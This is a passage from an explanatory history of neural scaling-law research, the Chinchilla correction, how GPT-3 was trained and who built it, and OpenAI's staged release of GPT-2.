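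A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A transformer can be deep, with many layers, or wide, with more numbers in each layer. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers. The type of network mattered more, as LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Someone planning a large model therefore had many fewer decisions to make, because increasing the model's size was a surer way to reduce the loss than searching for a better shape.

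### Dividing the compute

Because *C* ≈ 6*ND*, a laboratory with a fixed budget has to give up tokens to get parameters. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues needed to know how the loss falls during training as well as where it ends up. They fitted

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2100}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where *S* is the number of steps, adjusted to what training would need with very large batches. The term with *N* is the loss that the model would reach if training went on for ever. The term with *S* is the part that training has not yet removed.

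They then fixed the budget, wrote *S* in terms of *N* and looked for the *N* that gives the lowest loss. At that point the training term is about a tenth of the size term, so the most efficient use of the budget is to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above what it could eventually reach. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that researchers who stopped within 2% of the final loss could have reached the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times larger for far fewer steps.

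Repeating this for many budgets gave the rule for growth:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With 100 times the compute, the best model has 100<sup>0.73</sup>, or about 29, times the parameters and trains on 100<sup>0.27</sup>, or about 3.5, times the data. Nearly all of the extra data goes into batches three times as large, which many chips can share, and the number of training steps rises by only 15%. The transformer experiments built on the earlier work on batch sizes and confirmed that better models can use bigger batches, with the critical batch size doubling for every 13% fall in loss. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." The practical advice was to buy more chips and build a much bigger model, without worrying much about finding more text.

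Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws contradicted each other when extended far enough. Under the compute rule, training data grows slowly as compute increases, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, although each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The researchers concluded that the laws had to break down at or before the crossing, and guessed that it might mark the point where a model has learned all the reliable information in text. They thought it was many orders of magnitude away, but by the end of 2021 DeepMind had used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days on a single model.

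### Images, video, mathematics and code

The group next asked whether the laws were a peculiarity of language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, video frames, pictures together with their captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. The loss followed a power law in every case, once they added a constant:

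$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *x* can be parameters, data or compute. The constant *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the unpredictability of the data itself, which no model can remove. The other term measures how much the model still has to learn. On tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters had almost nothing left to learn. For language, even the largest models gave no usable estimate of *L*<sub>∞</sub>.

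Two further results bear on whether a lower loss makes a model more useful. Henighan and colleagues trained their image models a little further to name the object in a picture. Performance on this task kept improving with model size even when the loss on predicting pixels had nearly stopped falling, so the last small improvements in loss seemed to reflect useful knowledge. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than any in their training, but small and large models with the same training loss did about equally well on them.

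The best model size grew as about *C*<sup>0.7</sup> in every domain, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. The researchers had not expected such agreement. It was weaker evidence for the rule for dividing compute than it must have seemed at the time, because all the runs used the same 3,000-step warm-up, and a bias from the training set-up could have appeared in images and video as easily as in text. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction between the compute and data laws in images, and wrote that the best balance of model and data "may eventually change".

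Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied what a model trained on one kind of text gains when it learns another. They trained some models on English, or on an equal mix of English and other programming languages, before moving them to the language Python, and trained others on Python alone. For each pretrained model they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from nothing, to reach the same loss. They called this the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>. For models that had started with English alone, and when Python was scarce, it followed

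$$D_T = 1.9\times10^{4} \times D_F^{\,0.18} \times N^{0.38}$$

where *D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python in the further training. A model with 40 million parameters and only 300,000 characters of Python did as well as if it had seen about 1,000 times as much. Because the exponent on *N* is roughly double the one on *D*<sub>F</sub>, making the model ten times larger was worth about as much as collecting 100 times more Python.

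This gave a commercial reason to build one large general model and adapt it to many uses. But when Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than those trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification. Python was the only target they tested, and with the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning-rate warm-up did. Few others followed up on the question. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the test loss directly, without the conversion into units of data.

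### Who did the work

The founders deserve more credit for the scaling laws than for GPT-2. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, has ten authors, four of whom later became founders: Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Its contribution statement begins, "Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research." Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote the fast transformer code used in the experiments. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford assembled the text datasets, and Tom Henighan ran the comparison with LSTMs. Jack Clark and Chris Olah commented on drafts, as did Ilya Sutskever.

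| Paper | Authors | Future founders among them | Who led |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 10 | 4 | Kaplan and McCandlish |
| Henighan and colleagues, October 2020 | 19 | 4, plus Benjamin Mann | Kaplan and McCandlish |
| Hernandez and colleagues, February 2021 | 4 | 2 | Danny Hernandez, with McCandlish overseeing |

The later statements give more detail about individuals. In the October paper, Henighan ran the image and video experiments, and Mor Katz ran those with captions. Kaplan did the mathematics, led the data analysis and wrote the text. In the transfer study, Hernandez did most of the experiments and writing, while McCandlish made the dataset and Kaplan advised from the start. So the two physicists, Kaplan and McCandlish, did hands-on research as well as leading it.

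Amodei "provided guidance" on the January language paper and "advocated for a broad study of scaling laws" in the October one, but he did not run the experiments. That describes a research director who wanted the work done and supported it, which fits what he had argued since 2017. The work also depended on colleagues who never became founders. Radford helped with the code and text of the January paper, and helped assemble the videos and captioned pictures for the October one. Without OpenAI's code, datasets and computing clusters, Kaplan and McCandlish could hardly have trained models across such a range of sizes.

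### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question about how to divide compute and got a different answer. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million.

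They estimated the best balance in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the loss made a valley: models on one side were too small, and those on the other had too little text. The bottom of each valley gave the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

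$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that parameters and data should grow about equally. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73.

| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Data, 2020 rule | Parameters and data, 2022 rule |
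|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, a model of that size should be trained on 3.7 trillion, about twelve times as many. AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's own Gopher were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to the 2020 rule and GPT-3's example. This is early evidence about how the group's knowledge spread, because several laboratories built models in line with OpenAI's published conclusions, including the mistake, while most of the people who had reached those conclusions were still at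 OpenAI or had only just left.

The DeepMind researchers tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
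| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading tests for older pupils | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also needed only about a quarter of the compute to produce each token, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

The fitted formula helps to explain the result. With the original constants, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data adds 0.22. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.09 and 0.14. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its extra data lowers it by more, so its predicted loss is 1.92, compared with 1.97 for Gopher.

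The comparison had some flaws. The DeepMind team changed the training algorithm and how it split text into tokens, and because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was more likely to include some test passages. The team also did only two runs at that scale. But such details can't easily explain a ten-point gap on BIG-bench, and the valleys appeared again when the team repeated the experiment on two other collections of text, one of them computer code.

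The weakest part of the paper was the fitted formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the fit and could not recover the published constants. Their own fit gives an exponent for model size of 0.51 instead of DeepMind's 0.46, which brings the results of all three methods closer together.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. OpenAI's schedule lowered it over about 130 billion tokens, regardless of how much text a run was meant to use. After 10 billion tokens on this schedule, the learning rate has barely begun to fall, and the model's loss is higher than it would be on a schedule of the right length. This would make short runs look less useful than they are. The explanation is plausible, and DeepMind showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss. It did not show that the mismatch changes the best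 balance between parameters and data, and two studies in 2024 found that it has very little effect on that balance.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the omission of the embedding table from the parameter count. The table makes up most of a small model but very little of a large one. By their formula, a model with 100,000 other parameters has more than 2 million in the table, while one with 1.5 billion others has only about 54 million. Leaving the table out therefore understates a small model's size and training compute by the same large factor, but doesn't change the measured amount of training text. As models grow, the omitted share shrinks, so parameters and compute appear to grow faster than they really do, while data does not. This makes the exponent for parameters too high.

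To check the size of the effect, they assumed DeepMind's formula was right and used it to simulate training runs for 20 models in the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five very small real models. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

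In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues rebuilt the OpenAI experiment as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of up to 901 million parameters. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages.

| Change, added to those above unless noted | Exponent for model size |
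|---|---:|
| Settings close to the 2020 paper's | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser to each model, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out its computation along with the embeddings, although it makes up about 90% of the computation in the smallest models. The learning-rate warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training before it ended, so they trained at the wrong learning rate until then and needed extra text to get past it. The fixed batch size also hurt small models, because it left them with only a few hundred training steps.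 The final row matches DeepMind's answer with a constant learning rate, which rules out DeepMind's own explanation as the main one.

The two reconciliations overlap but disagree on how much each cause matters. Pearce and Song think the way parameters were counted explains most of the gap. Porian and colleagues find that it explains a bit more than a third, and that the warm-up and the tuning each explain about as much. They differ partly because they set out to explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for their batch size. Pearce and Song account for the 0.73, and Porian and colleagues mainly for the 0.88. Porian and colleagues' experiment is probably the better guide, since it trained far larger models and tested each cause separately. On either account, the error came from extrapolating to large models from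 small ones whose results the set-up had distorted.

Kaplan and colleagues had nearly spotted it. In a list of caveats, they wrote that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs and might have failed to tune some important setting. But they had also tested many learning-rate schedules on one model with 3 million parameters. They found little difference after long training and concluded that the choice mostly didn't matter, even though their rule for dividing compute depended on short runs.

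### What has held up

DeepMind corrected one exponent and kept most of the framework. Hoffmann and colleagues still assumed power laws, counted compute as 6*ND*, and agreed that a large model should stop training well before its loss reaches its lowest point. They also used small runs to plan a large one, which was the most valuable idea in the 2020 paper. The founders were right that scale improves language models predictably and that the details of a transformer's shape matter little, but wrong about how much text a large model needs. No founder co-wrote the correction or either of the two studies that explained it.

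Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Even that ratio is not always best, because both the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules minimize loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that a smaller model is useful when that cost matters. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text than either rule recommends, since the savings on every answer can outweigh the one-time cost of extra training.

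Research on scaling laws has grown without becoming much more careful. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 fitted a numerical law but only 19 came with the code for the analysis. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond the measured range a law can be trusted, a question the OpenAI group got wrong.

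There has been more progress on why the laws exist, which Kaplan and colleagues said they could not explain. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with distance, roughly as *n*<sup>−β</sup> for words *n* tokens apart. The second is how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text, with the remaining uncertainty after *n* tokens falling as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>.

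With *P* tokens of training text, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√*P*. A model can therefore learn to use words only up to a distance of about *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. Putting that distance into the formula for uncertainty gives a loss that falls towards its floor as

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

with nothing left to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in a set of short children's stories and in Wikipedia articles, then trained transformers on each, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate. The theory covers only the case where data is the limit. For the balance between parameters and data, which the 2020 paper got wrong, laboratories still have to run the experiments.

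## Who built GPT-3?

Dario Amodei designed and led the research on GPT-3, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann did much of the engineering. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors helped to found Anthropic or worked there by the end of its first year. None of the eight ran the computing clusters. Much of the model's design came from Alec Radford's earlier models.

### The design and the compute

GPT-3 is a much bigger GPT-2 with a few changes. It can process 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2. In every other layer, each token draws only on nearby tokens instead of all earlier ones, which saves computation.

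Brown and colleagues trained eight models with this design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained each on 300 billion tokens, so the models differed mainly in size. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which has 96 layers and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. The smallest has 12 layers and uses lists of 768 numbers.

The exact parameter count of the largest model is 174.6 billion, which gives a training compute of

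$$C \approx 6 \times (1.746\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) = 3.14\times10^{23}$$

operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. GPT-2 had needed only tens. The seven smaller models together took about 515, so for an extra 14% the team could see how each ability changed with size.

### Why train one very large model?

According to the GPT-3 paper's contribution statement, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued ..." and then applied the scaling laws to decisions about the size of the model and the dataset. Their January formula gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, against 2.22 for a hundredth as much. That drop in loss would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 11% to 17%. Brown and colleagues extended the power law by a factor of 100 and found that the measured losses departed from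 it slightly at most.

The scaling laws also affected how OpenAI used its compute. Google had already trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 67 times larger but took 2.8 times as much computation, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. So at least one other company could afford a training run of roughly GPT-3's cost in 2019, but it used the computation to train a small model for a very long time.

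DeepMind later found that OpenAI had made GPT-3 too large for its compute and trained it on too little text. At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, about twice as much text as OpenAI's team had collected.

The scaling laws predicted loss, but nobody had a formula for predicting a model's skills. Brown and colleagues wrote only that it was "plausible" that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt would also improve with size. Some researchers doubted that size would keep helping. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, doubling the size of the best models had recently raised accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points, and one group concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. So when OpenAI paid to train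 GPT-3, it could be fairly confident that loss would fall, but much less confident that the model would be useful.

Even after GPT-3's success, OpenAI wrote in its *Dario Amodei Press Statement*, prepared for the NeurIPS research conference in December 2020, that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling." Either some people at OpenAI were less confident in scaling than the founders' later interviews suggest, or the company was being careful with the press.

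### The supercomputer

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, aiming to build supercomputers on its cloud service. It announced the first one in May 2020, the same month as GPT-3. The machine had 10,000 GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications at once, and 285,000 ordinary processor cores, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020). Each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits a second. Microsoft claimed that the machine would have ranked fifth among the world's supercomputers, according to Data Center Dynamics.

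Patterson and colleagues list GPT-3's training as taking 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and using 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. The duration is the total computation divided by the combined measured speed of the chips, 24.6 trillion operations a second each. Brown and colleagues write that they used "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so the real run may well have taken longer, about a month if it used half the chips.

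The measured speed was a fifth of the V100's theoretical maximum of 125 trillion operations a second. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or from each other, and much of the engineering work is reducing those waits. If the software had reached a tenth of the maximum instead, the same run would have taken twice as long and cost about twice as much. Google reached 37% of its own chips' maximum when it trained a language model called T5 in 2019, so OpenAI's engineers were not uniquely good at this, though T5 was a much smaller model and ran on a different kind of chip.

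*OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices then available and take 355 years on a single GPU. Those figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, the smaller models and any failed attempts, which Patterson and colleagues warn are often part of the true cost.

### Splitting the model across chips

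GPT-3 was too big to fit on any one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Training needs additional memory for gradients, the results of each layer and the two running averages that the Adam algorithm keeps for every parameter.

When chips split a batch, each one normally holds a full copy of the model. A full copy of GPT-3 didn't fit on one chip, so the team also had to split the model, which it did in two ways.

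- **Within a layer.** Most of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers by a large table. In GPT-3 one of these tables has 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns. Eight chips could each hold 6,144 of the columns, compute their part of the answer and then combine the parts.
- **Between layers.** One group of chips could hold layers 1 to 24, the next group layers 25 to 48, and so on, with each group passing its results to the next. To keep the later groups from standing idle, engineers cut the batch into small portions and feed them through one after another.

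The numbers of chips and layers in each group are illustrative, because Brown and colleagues don't give the real ones. Both methods require chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow network would leave them idle.

Kaplan and McCandlish had found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss, so the team could choose a depth and width that divided neatly among the GPUs without worrying much about making the model worse.

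### Keeping the training stable

The team trained with 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 32-bit ones, to save memory and time. The smallest 16-bit number above zero is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Many gradients are smaller than that, so the computer would round them to zero and their parameters would stop updating. A standard remedy, called loss scaling, is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. For example, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ would be rounded to zero, but multiplying it by 1,024 gives about 10⁻⁵, which can be represented in 16 bits. Aditya Ramesh experimented with loss scaling for GPT-3, and Prafulla Dhariwal worked out how to save memory while training entirely in 16 bits.

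The opposite danger is that one strange batch of text produces an enormous gradient and throws the parameters far off course. To prevent this, the team limited the gradient's length to 1. In a network with two parameters, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, would shrink to (0.6, 0.8), giving a smaller step in the same direction.

The largest model used a learning rate one-tenth of the smallest model's. The rate rose over the first 375 million tokens, then fell to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion. Batches grew from about 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million, and the team measured the gradient noise scale during training to help choose the batch size. Amodei had put numerical stability on his 2017 list of basic ingredients, and GPT-3's training shows how much work it could take.

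### Collecting and cleaning the text

GPT-2's method of following Reddit links could not supply enough text, so the team went back to Common Crawl, the web archive that Radford had rejected for GPT-2. They downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes.

To choose what to keep, they trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl pages from better sources such as WebText, Wikipedia and books. It gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. They then kept pages at random, using a rule that works out as

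$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-9}$$

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 had a 0.2% chance. The randomness let in some writing that didn't resemble the preferred sources, to add variety to the training data. The team also removed documents that largely repeated others, which shrank the datasets by about 10% on average.

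| Source | Share of training | Times read | Tokens available, in billions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages kept from Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books, first collection | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books, second collection | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

The published figures are approximate. The shares add up to 101%, and 22% of 300 billion tokens would mean about 3.5 passes through WebText2. But they still show the team's policy, which was to train on the sources it trusted most two or three times and on less than half of Common Crawl.

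While cleaning the training data, the team tried to remove any passage that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They decided retraining would cost too much, so they dropped several tests, marked some scores as doubtful and compared results on the affected and unaffected questions. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 86.4% overall and 86.0% on the questions with no overlap, so the bug made little difference there. Experience mattered a lot in this work because a mistake in a training run this large could be too expensive to fix, while a small experiment could be rerun in an afternoon.

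### What GPT-3 could do

These are four of GPT-3's few-shot results, next to those of the best earlier systems, most of which had trained specially for the task.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE, average of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
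| WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without any examples. One reason for its mistakes is that nothing in the prompt showed that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so the model gave some probability to longer continuations. The team rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank at the end and put several completed ones in the prompt, which raised accuracy by ten points. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. GPT-3 also did slightly worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it needs several to recognise the pattern.

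On TriviaQA, GPT-3 had to rely on what it had learned in training, while the best earlier system could search 21 million documents for the answer. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 had 32 labelled examples for each task. It scored far below the best system but slightly above BERT-Large, a widely used Google model that had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples.

GPT-3's clear failure was WiC. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would score 50%, and none of the phrasings the team tried worked well. GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scale had therefore improved performance broadly but left some large gaps, which the smooth fall in loss did not indicate.

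### Who did which job

The GPT-3 paper's contribution statement is unusually detailed. This table groups its main entries by task and separates the people who were at Anthropic by the end of 2021 from the others.

| Task | Went to Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and leading the research | Dario Amodei | |
| Predicting the gains from scale | Kaplan, McCandlish | |
| Large-scale models, training infrastructure, splitting the model | Brown, Mann, Amodei | Dhariwal, Ryder, Ziegler, Wu |
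| Early method of splitting the model | | Child, Chen |
| Pretraining experiments | Brown, Mann, Amodei | Ryder |
| Half-precision training and loss scaling | | Dhariwal, Ramesh |
| Fast low-level code for the GPUs | | Gray |
| Making the clusters run the largest models efficiently | | Chess, Winter, Sigler, Hesse, Litwin, Berner |
| Collecting and filtering data | Mann | Radford |
| Test tasks and the software to run them | Brown, Mann, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan | Subbiah, Sastry |
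| Experiments with human readers | Askell | Sastry |
| Bias, misuse and other social effects | Clark | Agarwal, Herbert-Voss, Krueger |

Eight of the 31 people listed on the GPT-3 paper are also among the 22 listed on an Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). Five of the eight are among the seven people Anthropic counts as founders: Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Jack Clark. A sixth, Mann, appears as a co-founder on some lists. The other two are Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan. This overlap doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that half of GPT-3's authors left to start Anthropic. The comparison leaves out anyone who joined Anthropic without working on that paper, but there would have to be seven or eight such people for the claim to be right.

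Some people in the right-hand column also left OpenAI. By December 2020, Melanie Subbiah had left for a doctorate at Columbia, and OpenAI described Rewon Child's work there in the past tense. Adding both brings the number of departures to ten, still under a third of the total.

The claim is closer to the truth for the people at the centre of the project. Two of the four equal first authors, Brown and Mann, went to Anthropic. Subbiah also left OpenAI, so only Nick Ryder remained there. Anthropic also got three of the four people who ran the pretraining experiments and both of those who made the scaling predictions. But it got none of the six people who made the clusters run efficiently, and none of those who wrote the low-level GPU code or solved the problems of 16-bit training. The group that left knew how to plan a large training run and had written much of the software for one, but it had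 depended on specialists for that lower-level work.

### The dispute over credit

Amodei's complaint that Sam Altman played down his role was part of a longer quarrel about recognition. According to the account carried by To Vima, Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Altman and Greg Brockman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, since Amodei had contributed more to it. In his email to the board about Amodei's promotion in 2019, Altman also wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in."

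None of these incidents concerns GPT-3, and there is better evidence about who built it. The paper's contribution statement ends, "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." It also lists him among the people who wrote the infrastructure, ran the pretraining experiments and built the tests, so he did far more on GPT-3 than on the scaling-law papers, where he mostly gave guidance. As leader he probably had some say in the wording, but 30 other people, including Ilya Sutskever, put their names to the paper when OpenAI's executives were already fighting, which makes the credit more believable. The company's farewell notice seven months later deserves less weight because it is much vaguer, crediting Amodei only with "collaborating with the team".

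Radford has the strongest claim among those who didn't go to Anthropic. The statement credits him with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, the ability named in the paper's title. GPT-3 also used his architecture, his method of collecting text from the web and his advice on which tasks to test. He and Jeffrey Wu had built GPT-2, the model that the team scaled up. Sutskever had a smaller part in GPT-3 itself. The statement calls him an early advocate of scaling up such models and lists five people he advised, including Radford, none of whom was in the group that went to Anthropic.

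Some contributors to GPT-3 are not listed as authors on its paper. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that both Daniela Amodei and her brother worked on GPT-3. The paper doesn't list her as an author or mention her in the acknowledgements, so if the report is right, she probably worked as a manager. The acknowledgements thank David Luan, a GPT-2 author, for "initial support in scaling up this project", and Brockman, whom the Amodeis had kept off the language project, for helping to run the evaluations.

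Credit for a project like GPT-3 is hard to divide by person. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared work on such models to experiments at a particle accelerator, which need many people with different training. We can, with some confidence, credit the future founders with the decision to build a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, because Amodei led the project and Kaplan and McCandlish made the prediction behind that decision. Many more people shared the engineering work. In its press statement, OpenAI credited GPT-3 to all 31 authors and to "many others at OpenAI and elsewhere who provided support."

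## What did the group publish before leaving, and what did it hold back?

When Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, anyone could download the full GPT-2 model and read the scaling laws and a detailed description of GPT-3. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 itself, the software used to train it or the cleaned training text. His group published a surprising amount, given that former colleagues say Amodei had pushed for more secrecy since 2018.

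### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It released a paper, code for generating text and the smallest of the four models, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the WebText dataset. It released the other three models over the next nine months. OpenAI later corrected its parameter counts, so the sizes below are slightly larger than the ones it first published.

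| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with the model |
|---|---:|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of writing by all four models, and part of WebText |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a contract for sharing models with other organisations |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

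Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called the original decision to withhold code and data an unusual step. OpenAI said it withheld them for fear that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

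The announcement doesn't mention the danger of a race between labs. OpenAI did write that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", and it seems to have regarded such a slowdown as a drawback.

Of the three future founders who signed the announcement, only Jack Clark also signed the May update. He co-wrote the August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which defended staged release as a way to study each model's risks and benefits before releasing a larger one. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) described the episode as "wild-eyed technologists" making "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still go bankrupt by misjudging when. Willison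 adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### How quickly did others copy it?

The day after the announcement, the teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing the model and estimated that replicating it would take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

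Several groups followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did so with Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news. The Israeli company AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own copy of GPT-2 and decided not to release it. He argued in *Addendum* that even an imperfect model could save somebody much of the computation needed for a better one. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he complained at length about the documentation and error messages of Google's software. A fuller paper from OpenAI would not have solved these practical engineering problems.

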